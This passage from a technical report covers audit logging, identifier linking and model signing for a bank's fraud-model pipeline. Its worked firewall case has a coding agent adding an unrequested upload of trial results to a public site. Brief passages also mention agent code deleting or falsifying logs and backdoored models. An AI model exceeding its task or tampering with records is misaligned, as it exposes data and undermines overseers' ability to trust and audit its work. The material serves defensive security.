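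CloudTrail records the user in a field called "onBehalfOf". AWS's *Monitoring and auditing with CloudTrail* (2026), a draft for AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, explains that this field contains a user ID, which an analyst has to look up to get a name. The bank should keep the list matching IDs to names for as long as it keeps the logs, including the entries for people who have left.

Trusted identity propagation also has gaps. It works only in private spaces, and AWS doesn't support it for remote access. Scripts that run when a notebook's environment starts use only the execution role, so their actions are logged without a user's name. A user who switches to another role inside a notebook also loses the attached identity, though the log entry for the switch may help an analyst link the user to actions taken under the new role.

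A log entry under a user's name doesn't prove that the user was active at that time. AWS's *Trusted identity propagation with Amazon SageMaker Studio* explains that a long job keeps running with the permissions of the user who started it, for seven days by default, even if that user signs out and turns off the computer. A read at 3:10 on Sunday morning under a data scientist's name could therefore come from a job started on Thursday. If someone has stolen the data scientist's session, the log will also contain the victim's name. The entry identifies an account, and the analyst still has to establish who was using it.

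On Google's platform, whether the Data Access log identifies the caller depends on how the application signs in. If it uses individual credentials, the log records the individual account. If it uses a standard API key, the log records the service account tied to that key, whoever made the request. With keys for Google's simplified "express mode", customers get no Data Access entries. A single setting in the bank's application code could determine whether the security team can identify the caller. For shared identities, Microsoft's description of the Databricks audit table lists two fields, one for the person who ran something and another for the identity it ran as.

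No person starts automatic retraining runs, so the bank shouldn't attribute them to one in its logs. It can give the retraining pipeline a role that no human uses. If a log entry then shows that role being used from a notebook, something is wrong.

### What logging everything would cost

AWS charges $0.10 for every 100,000 data events it delivers to a customer's storage. If each of the bank's 300 daily training jobs reads 1,000 files, the resulting 300,000 data events would cost 30 cents a day. The price depends on the number of files, not their size. If the bank started training models on scanned checks, with each image in its own file, and every job read a million of them, the same 300 jobs would produce 300 million data events a day, which would cost $300.

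| What the bank logs | Data events a day | Cost a day | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training reads, 1,000 files per job | 300,000 | $0.30 | $110 |
| Training reads, 1 million files per job | 300 million | $300 | $109,500 |
| Calls to the fraud endpoint, assuming 2 million payments | 2 million | $2 | $730 |
| All reads of the model artifact store, assuming 20,000 | 20,000 | $0.02 | $7.30 |

These figures cover only delivery. The bank would also have to pay to store and search the logs. At a guess of 1.5 kilobytes per entry, 300 million entries a day come to about 450 gigabytes, and a SIEM that charges by volume could easily cost more than AWS does.

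The bank can record every download of its models' weights for two cents a day, so cost is no reason to leave that log off. It should probably also log every write to the artifact store, since someone could be replacing the fraud model, and every write to the training data, since someone could be changing labels. CloudTrail can log writes without logging reads, and training jobs usually read far more files than they write.

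The bank would then have no record of who read the training data. If an intruder used the shared role to copy a million scanned checks, the artifact log would not show it. The bank might learn from other evidence that someone had misused the role, but it wouldn't know which customers' checks the intruder had taken, so it might have to notify every customer whose checks were in the data. Turning on logging of reads after the break-in wouldn't help, because CloudTrail can't record past reads.

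The bank could reduce the loss by changing how it stores the data. If engineers packed the million images into 1,000 larger files, each job would again produce 1,000 read events, and the full log would cost 30 cents a day. An entry would be less precise, since it would show that someone read a file of 1,000 checks but not which ones they looked at, though for a breach investigation that is still much better than no record.

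AWS (2025) also offers summaries that condense data events into five-minute totals. One type shows who used a resource, how often and with which actions. The summaries cost $0.03 per 100,000 events on top of the normal charge, which would raise the bank's daily bill from $300 to $390. The bank could save money only by sending just the summaries to its SIEM and leaving the full events in cheap storage. Summaries would suit the training data, where the bank mainly wants to notice an unusual volume of reads. The bank has no reason to summarize events from the artifact store, where a single download matters and the full events cost very little.

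The bank could also log training reads for only its most sensitive data, such as the card payments, and leave reads of the rest unlogged. Which data to include depends on how much harm a breach would do, so the security team shouldn't decide alone. The bank should write down which logs are off and why. Otherwise, an investigator may take an empty search result as proof that nothing happened.

### How long to keep the logs

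CloudTrail keeps management events for 90 days at no charge, which is too short for many investigations of models. If someone replaced the fraud model on February 1 and the bank found out 103 days later, on May 15, the management events from the day of the change would be gone unless the bank had created a trail. The ShadowRay campaign may have run for about 14 months before Oligo identified it.

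For models, it makes more sense to count the log retention period from the day a version leaves production than from the date of each entry. Companies often count from the entry date and set one period for all logs. If version 14 stays in use for two years, a question about its training data could arise at the end of the second year, and under a one-year limit the bank would already have deleted every record of how it made that version.

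Selective logging makes long retention affordable. At the same guess of 1.5 kilobytes per entry, 20,000 daily reads of the artifact store add up to about 11 gigabytes a year, while the 300 million daily training reads would come to more than 160 terabytes. CloudTrail Lake, AWS's service for storing and querying events, charges $0.75 per gigabyte on one of its plans, so loading a year of artifact reads would cost about $8. The price includes the first year of storage, and customers can extend the period to ten years.

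Customers on Google's platform can keep audit logs longer by routing copies to other storage. Microsoft says Azure Databricks retains its own copy of audit logs for up to a year for security and fraud analysis. The bank shouldn't treat that copy as a backup, because the vendor keeps it for its own purposes.

### Sensitive data inside the logs

A log can expose the data the bank is trying to protect. Anything a SageMaker training job prints goes to CloudWatch Logs, AWS's general log service. Data scientists often print the first few rows of a table to check that it loaded correctly. If the table holds card payments, those rows end up in a log that operations staff and perhaps outside contractors can read. The rows stay in the log after the bank deletes the original table.

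Databricks' verbose logs have the same weakness, because a command may include a password or a customer's name. Google's request-response logging stores complete inputs and outputs by design. For the fraud model, it would create a second copy of the sampled card payments, which the bank would have to protect as carefully as the original.

Software can also expose secrets in its own logs. The release notes in *pypi mlflow 3.12.0* list a fix that removes the credentials of presigned links from MLflow's logs. Anyone who finds an unexpired link in a log could use it to fetch the file. Version 3.18.0 fixed several similar problems, including one in which a record of an AI agent's activity could expose the API keys of the agent's tools. These fixes don't clean up old entries, so a team that upgrades should also search its stored logs and replace any credentials it finds there.

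AWS avoids part of this problem by leaving out or hiding the content of requests. An investigator may find that frustrating, but an audit log without customer data is much easier to share with analysts and keep for years. If the bank also needs the content, it can store that content separately, for a shorter time, and give fewer people access.

Detailed logs also record what employees do. A manager could use the times of every command that 60 data scientists ran to measure how long each of them worked. In some countries, the bank may have to consult staff representatives before collecting such logs. It would help to state in advance that the logs are for security investigations and to record who searches them.

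Databricks gives conflicting advice about exporting its logs. The *Audit log reference* strongly discourages customers from moving the data outside the platform, because this can expose sensitive information. Elsewhere, Databricks recommends sending audit logs to a SIEM so that analysts can compare them with other records. A bank can compromise by sending the SIEM the user, time, action and command identifier of each entry and keeping the command text in Databricks. If an entry looks suspicious, one of the few analysts with access can use its identifier to look up the command text.

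## Linking pipeline records to security records

Even with all these logs turned on, an analyst at the bank may be unable to connect them. The firewall log contains network addresses, the storage log contains roles and file names, and MLflow contains runs and model versions. To trace a suspicious connection to the person behind it, the analyst needs shared values that link an entry in one log to an entry in the next.

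### The identifiers an investigation needs

Nine identifiers cover most investigations of a model, and each tends to disappear at a particular point.

| Identifier | Where it first appears | Where it disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Login, or the request that starts a job | The notebook or job starts acting under a shared role |
| Execution role | Cloud audit log | Another service, such as the MLflow server, fetches a file under its own role |
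| Job | Scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines | Firewall and storage logs have no field for it |
| Code commit | Code repository | Someone runs code from a notebook or with unsaved changes |
| Dataset version | Data store | The job changes the data before training on it |
| Model version | Model registry | The storage log contains only a file name |
| Artifact hash | The training job, if anyone computes it | The registry doesn't store it, or nobody checks it again |
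| Machine | Cloud audit log or scheduler | The provider deletes the machine when the job ends |
| Network address | Firewall log | Another machine receives the same address |

Each of the bank's logs only has to share one identifier with another log, not contain all nine. The job number is the best one to use, because a job has one commit, one role and one starting time. An analyst can then trace a firewall entry to a person in three lookups, from address to machine, machine to job, and job to person. If each lookup works 90% of the time, independently of the others, the analyst identifies the person in only about 73% of cases.

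A person is easiest to link to a role when a job starts, because SageMaker's log entry for the start request contains both. Elastic's rule for unusual roles relies on this. The optional identity settings extend the link to later entries, but in Studio Classic, AWS adds the user's label only to requests that use the notebook's own role session or a role assumed from it. The label is missing if a data scientist pastes a different access key into the notebook.

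Commits are an imperfect record of the code a job ran. MLflow doesn't automatically add a commit label to runs of notebook code, and the label may be missing from other runs too. ElisonSherton, in *No Default logging of system tags*, reported that the automatic labels were missing from runs created through one of MLflow's programming interfaces. Nobody replied, so this could be a fault or a misunderstanding, but a team that uses that interface should check its runs. A commit also doesn't include edits that the data scientist hadn't committed when the job started.

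The tracker may record only a dataset's location, but the investigator needs to know its contents. Databricks warns that the recorded source may not reproduce the dataset exactly if someone transformed the data first. Two training jobs at the bank could list the same table of card payments even though one dropped every payment to a particular merchant. Recording a hash of the data as the model receives it would show that the two jobs used different data.

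### Events at the points where a model changes

The bank can have its platform publish an event, a short structured message, whenever something important happens, instead of reconstructing each change from several logs. In 2020, Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted developers to identify "high impact activities", which correspond fairly directly to seven points in the pipeline.

| Point | What the event should contain |
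|---|---|
| Job submission | Person or agent, role, commit, dataset version, job number |
| Notebook start | Person, role, machine, network address |
| Dataset change | Person or pipeline, old and new version, number of changed rows |
| Model registration | Job number, model version, hash of the weights file |
| Approval | Approver, model version, hash of the file they approved |
| Deployment | Person or pipeline, endpoint, old and new version, hash |
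| Rollback | The same as for deployment, with the reason |

Existing products cover some of these. The open-source version of MLflow can send webhooks, which are messages sent to a web address when a certain event occurs. MLflow's *Webhooks* lists events for new models, new model versions, and changes to tags and aliases. At the bank, these events would cover registration and deployment, and approval if reviewers record it with a tag. They don't cover job submissions, notebook starts or changes to data. The feature is experimental and works only if MLflow keeps its records in a SQL database.

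The messages contain little that would help an investigator. According to MLflow's source code, the message about a new alias contains the model's name, the alias and the version number. If the engineer points "champion" at version 14, the message won't identify the engineer or include the previous version, the hash or a network address. A message about a new version has a field for the run that produced it, but the field can be empty. A rollback to version 13 would look like any other alias change, so the receiving program has to store the previous version to recognize one. The documentation describes the event as the creation of an alias, so the bank should test whether moving an existing alias triggers it.

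By default, MLflow does not send webhooks to private network addresses, and its documentation advises against changing this in production. The restriction makes it harder for attackers to reach internal systems through the server, as they did in August 2026 using a different flaw. A SIEM usually has a private address, so the bank would need a receiver with a public address to forward the messages to it.

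Databricks has its own registry webhooks. Databricks' *Create* lists events for new versions, changes of stage (such as from testing to production) and requests to change stage, which can serve as approval requests. Its example of a changed tag includes the user's email address, but its example of a new comment refers only to "a user". A team that needs the user's name should check a real message of each type.

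If the bank writes its own event for deployment, the release of version 14 of the fraud model could produce this record:

| Field | Value | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Event number | 48213 | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing event |
| Action and result | Deployment, succeeded | Separates real changes from failed attempts |
| Time of action | October 6, 2026, 10:00:04 UTC | Places the change in a timeline |
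| Time of sending | October 6, 2026, 10:00:06 UTC | A long delay suggests an outage or interference |
| Person | ml-engineer-07 | Whom to ask |
| Approver | model-reviewer-02 | Shows whether a second person agreed |
| Execution role | release-pipeline | Links to the cloud audit log |
| Model and versions | fraud, from 13 to 14 | Distinguishes a release from a rollback |
| Artifact hash | 9f2c...b41e | Links to the weights file |
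| Training job | 88120 | Links to the scheduler |
| Code commit | 4e1b7c9 | Links to the code repository |
| Dataset version | card-payments, 212 | Finds other models trained on the same data |
| Machine | release-runner-3 | Links to EDR |
| Network address | 10.20.4.17 | Links to the firewall log |

The record has two times because they can differ by hours after an outage. MLflow's timestamp gives only the time of sending. The bank should use UTC in every record, since local time repeats an hour each autumn when the clocks go back.

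The release service should fill in the fields from systems it can check, not copy them from the request. It can get the person's identity from the login service and compute the hash of the file the endpoint is about to load. If it copied the hash from the registry, the record would look correct even if someone had overwritten the file.

### Raw logs, a common schema or purpose-made events

The bank could forward every log to the SIEM unchanged. This is the quickest option, and it preserves the original evidence, which matters if an employee later disputes what happened. But analysts then have to learn every log format, and any identifiers missing from the logs will still be missing.

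A second option is to translate the logs into a common schema, an agreed set of event types and field names, so that one query works on many sources. The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is a widely supported schema for security logs. VentureBeat reports that CrowdStrike's SIEM can read OCSF records and that Palo Alto Networks can send its logs to Amazon's security data store in that format. AWS says the trading company eightcap used OCSF to combine logs from AWS, its own infrastructure and its trading systems. AWS helped found OCSF, so it has an interest in publicizing such examples.

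OCSF's support for AI is recent and fits language models better than the bank's fraud model. AWS's *OCSF Achieves ITU Support* describes AI fields added in version 1.8.0 on March 16, 2026. They cover the model and the messages it exchanges, including the number of tokens (pieces of text) it uses. In lmodel's *Class*, a published rendering of the schema, the fields attach to only three types of event: requests to a programming interface, data store activity and process activity. Tenzir's documentation of the schema lists a provider, name, identifier and version for the model. The bank could record version 14 there, but the model's part of the record has no field for the training job, the dataset or the hash. The bank would have to find general OCSF fields for these or put them in "unmapped", which holds data outside the schema.

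OpenTelemetry, the other common choice, comes from the teams that keep software running. It standardizes traces, which use a shared identifier to follow one request through several programs. Each step in a trace is called a span. In *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, Wang (2026) reports that OpenTelemetry's field names for generative AI moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and still had the status "Development" and no official release as of August 21. Wang works for TrueFoundry, which sells an AI gateway and exports its data through OpenTelemetry. The conventions cover model calls, document searches, agents and their tools. Wang lists no operations for training or releasing a model, so the conventions would help the bank more with the agents that write its code than with its fraud model. According to AWS, the maintainers of OCSF and OpenTelemetry have started working together, which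 could eventually spare companies from translating between the two.

The third option is for the pipeline to publish purpose-made events like the deployment record above, which contain the right identifiers from the start. The bank might publish about 500 a day (300 job submissions, 100 notebook starts and 100 of everything else), compared with its 300,000 data events. However, somebody has to write the code for each event and maintain it through every upgrade, and vendors' ready-made detection rules won't recognize the custom fields. The pipeline also can't report what happens outside it, such as an intruder overwriting the weights file directly in storage.

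A combination makes the most sense for the bank. It can publish the seven types of event in OCSF's format, with the extra identifiers in additional fields, and forward the raw storage, firewall and cloud audit logs to check those events against. It has little reason to translate all its experiment records. Databricks' *MLflow system tables reference* describes a preview feature that lets privileged users search run records across all workspaces in a region and set alerts on them. An analyst with a job number could look up the details there, so the SIEM wouldn't need a second copy.

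### Tracing one firewall alert

Suppose the bank's firewall raises an alert with the time 03:12:00, because a machine at the address 10.20.7.31 has sent 40 megabytes to an unfamiliar website. An analyst opens the alert at 08:30, when the machine no longer exists. The analyst collects these records, with all times in UTC:

| Time | Source | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 17:40 the day before | Agent platform | A data scientist asks a coding agent to try 20 settings for the fraud model |
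| 00:58:20 | Scheduler | The agent submits job 91544 with commit c07d2e1 |
| 01:05:10 | Address assignments | Machine A starts for job 91544 and receives 10.20.7.31 |
| 03:08:02 | SIEM | The firewall's entry arrives, bearing the time 03:12:00 |
| 03:10:10 | Address assignments | Machine A shuts down and releases the address |
| 03:10:50 | Address assignments | Machine B starts for job 91551 and receives 10.20.7.31 |

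The data must have come from machine A, although the firewall's timestamp matches machine B. The SIEM received the firewall's entry almost four minutes before the time written in it. Entries from every other device arrive a second or two after their own timestamps, so the SIEM's clock is probably right and the firewall's is at least 3 minutes and 58 seconds fast. Machine B didn't exist yet when the entry arrived.

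The scheduler's record connects machine A to job 91544, the coding agent and the commit. The commit contains a line, written by the agent, that uploads the results of each trial to a public chart-sharing website. The address in the code matches the one in the firewall log. The data scientist confirms the request for 20 trials but says nobody asked for an upload. The likely explanation is therefore a careless agent, although the bank still has to find out whether the uploaded results contained anything confidential.

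The match between the addresses in the code and the firewall log matters because a commit only shows which code the bank told the machine to run, and a job can download and run more code once it starts. If the addresses hadn't matched, the analyst would have had to continue without the machine's disk or memory.

Clock errors cause more harm when addresses are reassigned more often. Suppose the bank has 25 addresses for training machines and uses all of them around the clock. With 300 two-hour jobs a day, each address goes to a new job 12 times a day. If the firewall clock were four minutes fast, about one alert in 30 would be matched to the wrong job. If it were an hour fast, perhaps because of a time zone mistake, about half would be. The remedy is to synchronize all devices to one time source and have the SIEM store each entry's arrival time next to its original timestamp, as it did here.

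Many companies also route their machines' traffic through a single outside address. A firewall beyond that point would log the same address for all 25 jobs running at 03:08. To tell the jobs apart, the bank would need the log from the device that translates the addresses, including each connection's port number.

### Work done by AI agents

The analyst could distinguish the agent from the data scientist only because the bank had given the agent its own identity. If the agent had used the data scientist's credentials, the logs would have shown the data scientist submitting jobs at one in the morning. A rule that flags unusual working hours would have raised false alarms every night, and the analysts would have learned to ignore them. A separate identity also lets the bank limit what the agent may do and disable it without locking out the data scientist.

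The bank also needs a record of who delegated the work, because an agent's name doesn't identify anyone who can explain the task. The record should include the person, a reference to the request, the permissions the agent received and when they expire. The platform that grants the permissions should write the record, since an agent could be wrong about its own instructions. AWS already logs what outside companies' products do in a customer's account with temporary delegated access, and a bank could handle its own agents in much the same way.

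*AOS tracing with OCSF*, published by the software security nonprofit OWASP, provides sample records for agents. The samples treat each action as an API call and list the actor's type as "AI Agent". In one sample, an agent called PlannerAgent hands a task to ExecutorAgent. The record lists both agents, their machines, the session and a trace identifier that later steps can share, so an analyst could follow the task from one agent to another. None of the samples identifies the person who started the work, so the bank would have to add that. Much of the information about the agents is in the "unmapped" part of the record, where a standard OCSF query may miss it.

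The OWASP records include a field called "reasoning", with values such as "User requested customer information". An analyst can use this field as a lead, but it doesn't prove that a user made the request. The tool call and its result are better evidence, especially if the program that ran the tool logged them.

Connecting a tool call to network traffic requires one more identifier. One of the OWASP samples contains the source's network address and the destination's name and port, which an analyst can match to a firewall entry. But when many agents share a machine, the match again depends on timing, much as it did when the ROME team compared its firewall's timestamps with training traces. A more reliable method is to send each sandbox's outgoing traffic through a proxy, a server that forwards it, and have the proxy log the session's identifier. The proxy should identify the session from the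 sandbox where the connection originated, because an agent could supply the wrong identifier. Where a proxy is impractical, the bank can give each session its own network address.

Agent traces also have gaps. Wang points out that spans for planning and tool use appear only if the agent's software has code to produce them, and that a gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it. An agent that runs a command directly on its machine may therefore leave a process record in EDR but nothing in the gateway's log.

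### Records that an intruder can change

A compromised job can record false information about itself. Databricks' *Enrich traces* explains that the code running in a trace can override the automatically recorded commit, script name and other details. This has legitimate uses, but an intruder could use it to attribute a job to harmless code. Databricks' *Attach custom tags and metadata* explains that users can change tags later but can write metadata only once. Using metadata therefore protects accurate records from later edits, but it also preserves any false information written at the start.

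Signatures have a similar limit. MLflow can sign each webhook with a secret it shares with the receiver, which can then check that the message came from someone who has the secret and that nobody altered it on the way. MLflow recommends rejecting messages more than about five minutes old, so that nobody can record a genuine message and resend it later. But an intruder who controls the MLflow server can sign false messages. Signed records about models, the subject of a framework announced in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025), have the same weakness, because a signature is only as trustworthy as the system that holds the key.

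Events can also fail to reach the SIEM. By default, MLflow retries a failed webhook up to three times, waiting about one, two and four seconds, and only for certain errors. If the receiver restarts and returns errors for a minute, MLflow stops retrying after roughly ten seconds and the event is lost. An intruder could also block events by disabling the webhook, which requires administrator rights if MLflow's login function is on, but can presumably be done by anyone who can reach the server if it is off.

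An intruder may also try to delete records afterwards. When a user deletes a run, MLflow only hides it, but a separate cleanup command permanently removes the run and its files. According to Microsoft, the searchable tables of experiments on Databricks include when a user deleted an experiment, which helps an investigator who knows to check. Training code written by an intruder or an agent could also delete records. *Let It Flow* lists manipulating logs among the deceptive behaviors that agents should avoid, so its researchers evidently consider this a realistic risk.

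The defense against all of this is to collect records independently of the job. The job's role may need permission to add log entries, but it shouldn't be able to change or delete them. The bank can copy the logs within seconds to a separate cloud account that no data scientist or training job can modify. It should also rely on records that the job can't write, such as the cloud audit log, the scheduler's history and the firewall log. If a job's own record lists one commit and the scheduler's lists another, the analyst should generally trust the scheduler and investigate the job.

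### Noticing when records stop

Upgrades can break these links without causing an error. Greptime (2026) lists the changes in each release of OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI, including the renaming of "gen_ai.system" to "gen_ai.provider.name" in version 1.37. After such an upgrade, a detection rule that searched for the old name would keep running but find nothing, which could be mistaken for an absence of suspicious activity. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* says that existing software based on version 1.36 or earlier should not switch to newer conventions by default. This prevents some unexpected breaks, but two teams at the bank could then use different names for the same field for years. Similarly, one user lost the source identity label in the move to the newer SageMaker Studio.

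The bank therefore needs an alarm for missing events, ideally one that compares two independent sources. For each job in the cloud audit log, the SIEM looks for a submission event with the same job number and raises an alert if none arrives within 15 minutes. If the audit log shows 300 jobs and the pipeline reported 297, the gap could come from failed deliveries or from jobs that somebody started outside the pipeline, and both are worth investigating. Matching job numbers is better than comparing totals, because a forged event could hide a missing one in the totals.

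A simpler alarm goes off when no events are recorded for a set period, but it suits only frequent events. If the bank's 300 daily jobs start at random times throughout the day, an average hour has 12.5 submissions, and the chance of an hour with none is about one in 270,000. An hour without any would almost certainly mean a fault. If an average of only one job an hour starts at night, the chance of an empty hour is 37%, and the same alarm would go off several times before morning. Rollbacks may happen only once a month, so going days without one does not indicate a fault.

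The bank can generate rare events itself. Every morning, an automated test could submit a small job, register the result as a dummy model, deploy it to a test endpoint and roll it back. The SIEM should then receive an event for each step. MLflow's built-in webhook test is less useful here because it sends a sample message without changing anything in the registry, so it checks that messages can get through but not that a real change produces one.

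The test should also check the contents of each event, because a broken link often leaves the event in place and empties one field. The bank can track the share of job submissions that include a person or agent, a role and a commit. If 98% of them included a person on Monday and none did after Tuesday's upgrade, the security team should treat the drop as an outage, even though all 300 events arrived.

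## Checking that the deployed model is the one that was approved

The deployment event in the bank's SIEM contains a hash of the weights file that went live. To check that this is the approved model, the bank needs to compare that hash with the hash of the file its reviewers approved, because access logs don't include this comparison.

An access log records who wrote to a file but doesn't show whether the contents are correct. To conclude from logs alone that version 14 of the fraud model is unaltered, an analyst would have to know that the logs cover every way of changing the file and that every recorded write was legitimate. The storage log doesn't cover the copy on the endpoint's disk. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry specification for protecting software between source code and users, advises against this kind of inference. A company can in theory set permissions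 so that only the official pipeline can make releases, but SLSA's guidance calls such settings "almost impossible to get right and keep right".

A cryptographic check compares the hash of the model file with the hash of the approved version. If they don't match, the program that loads the model can refuse the file and raise an alert. Hawkins showed that write access to storage was enough to replace a SageMaker model, and recommends such integrity checks alongside storage logs.

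### From hash to alert

The check begins when the training job ends and the bank's training platform makes a manifest, a list of every file in the model with its hash. A model is usually a folder of weights, settings and other files. If the manifest covered only the weights, an intruder could edit a settings file without the check detecting it, for example to raise the fraud score at which the bank blocks a payment.

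The platform then signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the manifest and that nobody has changed it since. An intruder who overwrites the weights can write a new manifest too, but can't sign it as the platform. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry coalition that includes Google, NVIDIA and IBM, recommends signing as early as possible, because an insider could alter a model between training and publication. It also describes a second signature at publication as useful. At the bank, the platform would sign when job 88120 finishes, and an approval service would sign again when the reviewer accepts version 14. The approval service has to verify the platform's signature first, or it might approve a file that somebody changed after the platform signed.

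The platform also signs a provenance statement, which records how it made the model. For version 14, the statement would contain the job number, the code commit, version 212 of the card payment table and the hash of the finished model. The bank should sign the model's bill of materials too. CoSAI's format allows signed claims about a model's properties, such as its test score, although the signature shows only who made the claim and doesn't show that it is true.

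Before the endpoint loads the model, it checks that the signer is on the bank's list of permitted identities and that the signature matches the manifest. It then hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. Finally, it checks that the provenance statement meets the bank's rules, for instance that the training data came from an approved table. CoSAI advises checking right after download and ideally again just before the model is loaded into memory, since someone could alter the file on disk in between.

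The endpoint also has to check the version. As Kliukovkin explains in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), an older model keeps its valid signature, so an intruder could replace version 14 with version 9 and pass a check of the signer alone. The bank can prevent this by writing the expected version, or the exact hash, into the endpoint's settings.

Kliukovkin proposed checks of this kind for KServe, open-source software that runs models as services, and the proposal was still under review in July 2026. In the proposal's "enforce" mode, the model doesn't start if the check fails for any reason, including a missing signature or a crash of the checking program. A missing signature has to count as a failure because anyone who controls the storage can delete the signature. In "warn" mode, the model starts anyway and the platform records the problem. Kliukovkin intends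 this mode only for a limited period while a company adds signatures to its existing models, and stresses that it guarantees nothing.

Enforcement lets an intruder who corrupts the stored file stop new copies of the fraud model from starting. Kliukovkin accepts that trade-off, and the bank could too if it kept a clean copy of every approved version in storage that the shared role can't write to.

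The endpoint sends the result of each check to the SIEM, with the model, version, expected and actual hashes, signer and machine. It should report successes too. If the fraud model starts on a new machine and no result arrives, someone may have bypassed the check.

### The formats and who uses them

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes a signature format from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). An OMS signature is a separate file that contains the manifest and a signature over it, so nobody has to repackage the model. Companies can sign with their existing keys and certificates or with Sigstore, an open-source signing system that doesn't require them to store long-term keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the training pipeline proves its identity through a login service and receives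 a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore also records the signature in a transparency log, which the company can check for unexpected signatures. A bank that doesn't want to disclose its releases in a public log can run its own Sigstore.

Version 1.0 of the signing software came out in April 2025. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), released that October, still carries the label "alpha". In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a July 2026 podcast, Maruseac said that version 1.2 would follow soon and that version 2 would combine several statements about a model in one file. Each statement currently needs its own file, so a model that has gone through many steps could come with tens of them. The format for version 2 was still undecided. One proposal was to put each statement on its own line, but then somebody could delete a line.

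NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its public catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Maruseac said that Kaggle's upload software also generates signatures. Red Hat's *Release Notes* list a component that validates models on a company's own machines. But Kliukovkin reports that checking signatures when a service downloads a model is still manual, so many signed models probably go into production unchecked.

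OMS stores its manifest as an in-toto statement. In-toto is a general format for signed claims about software, and each statement identifies the files it describes by their hashes. Sigstore's *Cosign v3 is now available* lists three large software distribution sites, Homebrew, PyPI and Maven Central, that have adopted in-toto statements signed with Sigstore.

SLSA recommends a format for provenance and sets levels for how well a company protects the system that produces it. Provenance is harder to forge at higher levels. The current version, 1.2, was released in November 2025 and added requirements for managing source code (SLSA, 2025). SLSA's published case studies include Google and SUSE. SLSA was designed for conventional software and has no requirements for training data, so a model could meet its highest build level and still have learned from false labels.

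### Signed originals and converted copies

A signature also stops applying when somebody converts the model. People often quantize a language model, rounding its weights to fewer bits, to make it small enough for ordinary computers. This creates a new file with a new hash, and a third party has usually made it.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face, 198 of which qualified for the study. None recorded the full software environment that produced the files, so an outsider couldn't repeat the conversion from the published record and compare the results. The original weights and other main inputs were available for 148 of the 198.

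Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four collections that did disclose their inputs. They could not reproduce any of the files from the published descriptions alone. Once they added the missing compiler setting and exact rounding recipe, seven of the eight matched bit for bit on one common type of processor and five on another. The trial was small, but it suggests that poor records are a bigger obstacle than any inherent randomness in the conversion. If the bank wants to run a quantized model, it can avoid the problem by doing its own conversion of the signed original and signing the result.

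### Atlas

These signatures can be trusted only if the machine that produces them is secure. An administrator who controls the training server could change the model before the server signs it. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) proposes a framework that protects this step with special hardware.

Atlas's two main components are a transparency service, which collects signed records from every stage of a model's lifecycle, and a verification service, which checks them. A small program running beside each pipeline hashes its inputs and outputs, monitors the work and signs a record at the end. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through training to its original data. The records go into an append-only log that makes later changes detectable.

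In Atlas, the pipeline runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the processor isolates even from administrators. The processor can also produce signed evidence of which software is running there. The prototype uses Intel's version of this technology, and the three researchers work at Intel. GPU protection was less mature when they wrote. Atlas secured data moving between the main processor and the GPU, but the researchers expected only later hardware to protect the GPU fully.

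Atlas's threat analysis considers a dishonest operator of the training machines, a compromised site that distributes models, and a producer who conceals what went into a model. Isolation protects against the operator, and hashes and signatures expose changes made by the distribution site. Atlas relies on a complete record of inputs to counter the producer. This seems the weakest defense, because the record can include only what passed through a monitored pipeline. Atlas also assumes that the transparency service and the verifiers are honest, and it excludes physical attacks on the hardware. The paper supports its defenses by argument and does not test them with staged attacks.

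The researchers tested Atlas on two pipelines that fine-tuned existing models, meaning they trained them further for a specific task. One used BERT, a language model for analyzing text, and the other used a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Atlas made training less than 8% longer in every test, mostly because writing the records took time. Storing earlier results cut verification time by up to half. The researchers call these tests preliminary and don't report the underlying times. They leave training across several protected machines to future work.

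If the bank ran all 300 of its daily two-hour jobs under Atlas, an 8% overhead would add 48 machine-hours a day. If it retrained its 40 production models nightly and protected only the final training run of each, the overhead would be 6.4 machine-hours a day.

### Code inside model files

A file with a valid signature can still be unsafe to open. Pickle files can run code when a program loads them, so the bank should scan each model before signing it. A scanner reads the file's instructions without running them and looks for actions that a model shouldn't need, such as starting another program. Many scanners depend on lists of known dangerous functions, so they can miss unlisted ones.

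Refusing formats that can contain code is safer. Safetensors, a common alternative, stores the weights as plain numbers with a description of how to arrange them. CoSAI gives a ban on pickle files as an example of a rule a company might enforce at deployment. This ban would have stopped the replacement models in Hawkins's tests, which were pickle files containing code that ran after deployment. The bank has to apply the rule to the file the endpoint loads, because a model's folder may hold the same weights in both formats. Some models also need separate program files, which the manifest should cover.

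Neither a scan nor a safer format reveals what the weights do. Maruseac said that people discover a malicious model only when they run it, and even that may not be enough. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes backdoored models that misbehave only when an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

Liu and Tsai tested how much tampering a statistical check would miss when the verifier has an honest copy for comparison. Small changes scattered over as much as 0.2% of the weights could pass as normal differences between machines. A targeted change to the part of the model that represents words as numbers also escaped the check. A scanner without an honest copy would presumably do worse. Liu and Tsai therefore rely on exact matches instead of statistics.

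### A replacement after approval

Suppose version 14 goes live on October 6. At 02:14 on October 9, an intruder uses the shared notebook role to overwrite the stored weights with a model that ignores payments to one merchant. The storage log records a write by the shared role, and the registry still lists version 14 as approved. The running copies of the endpoint still have the original weights in memory, so they keep scoring payments correctly.

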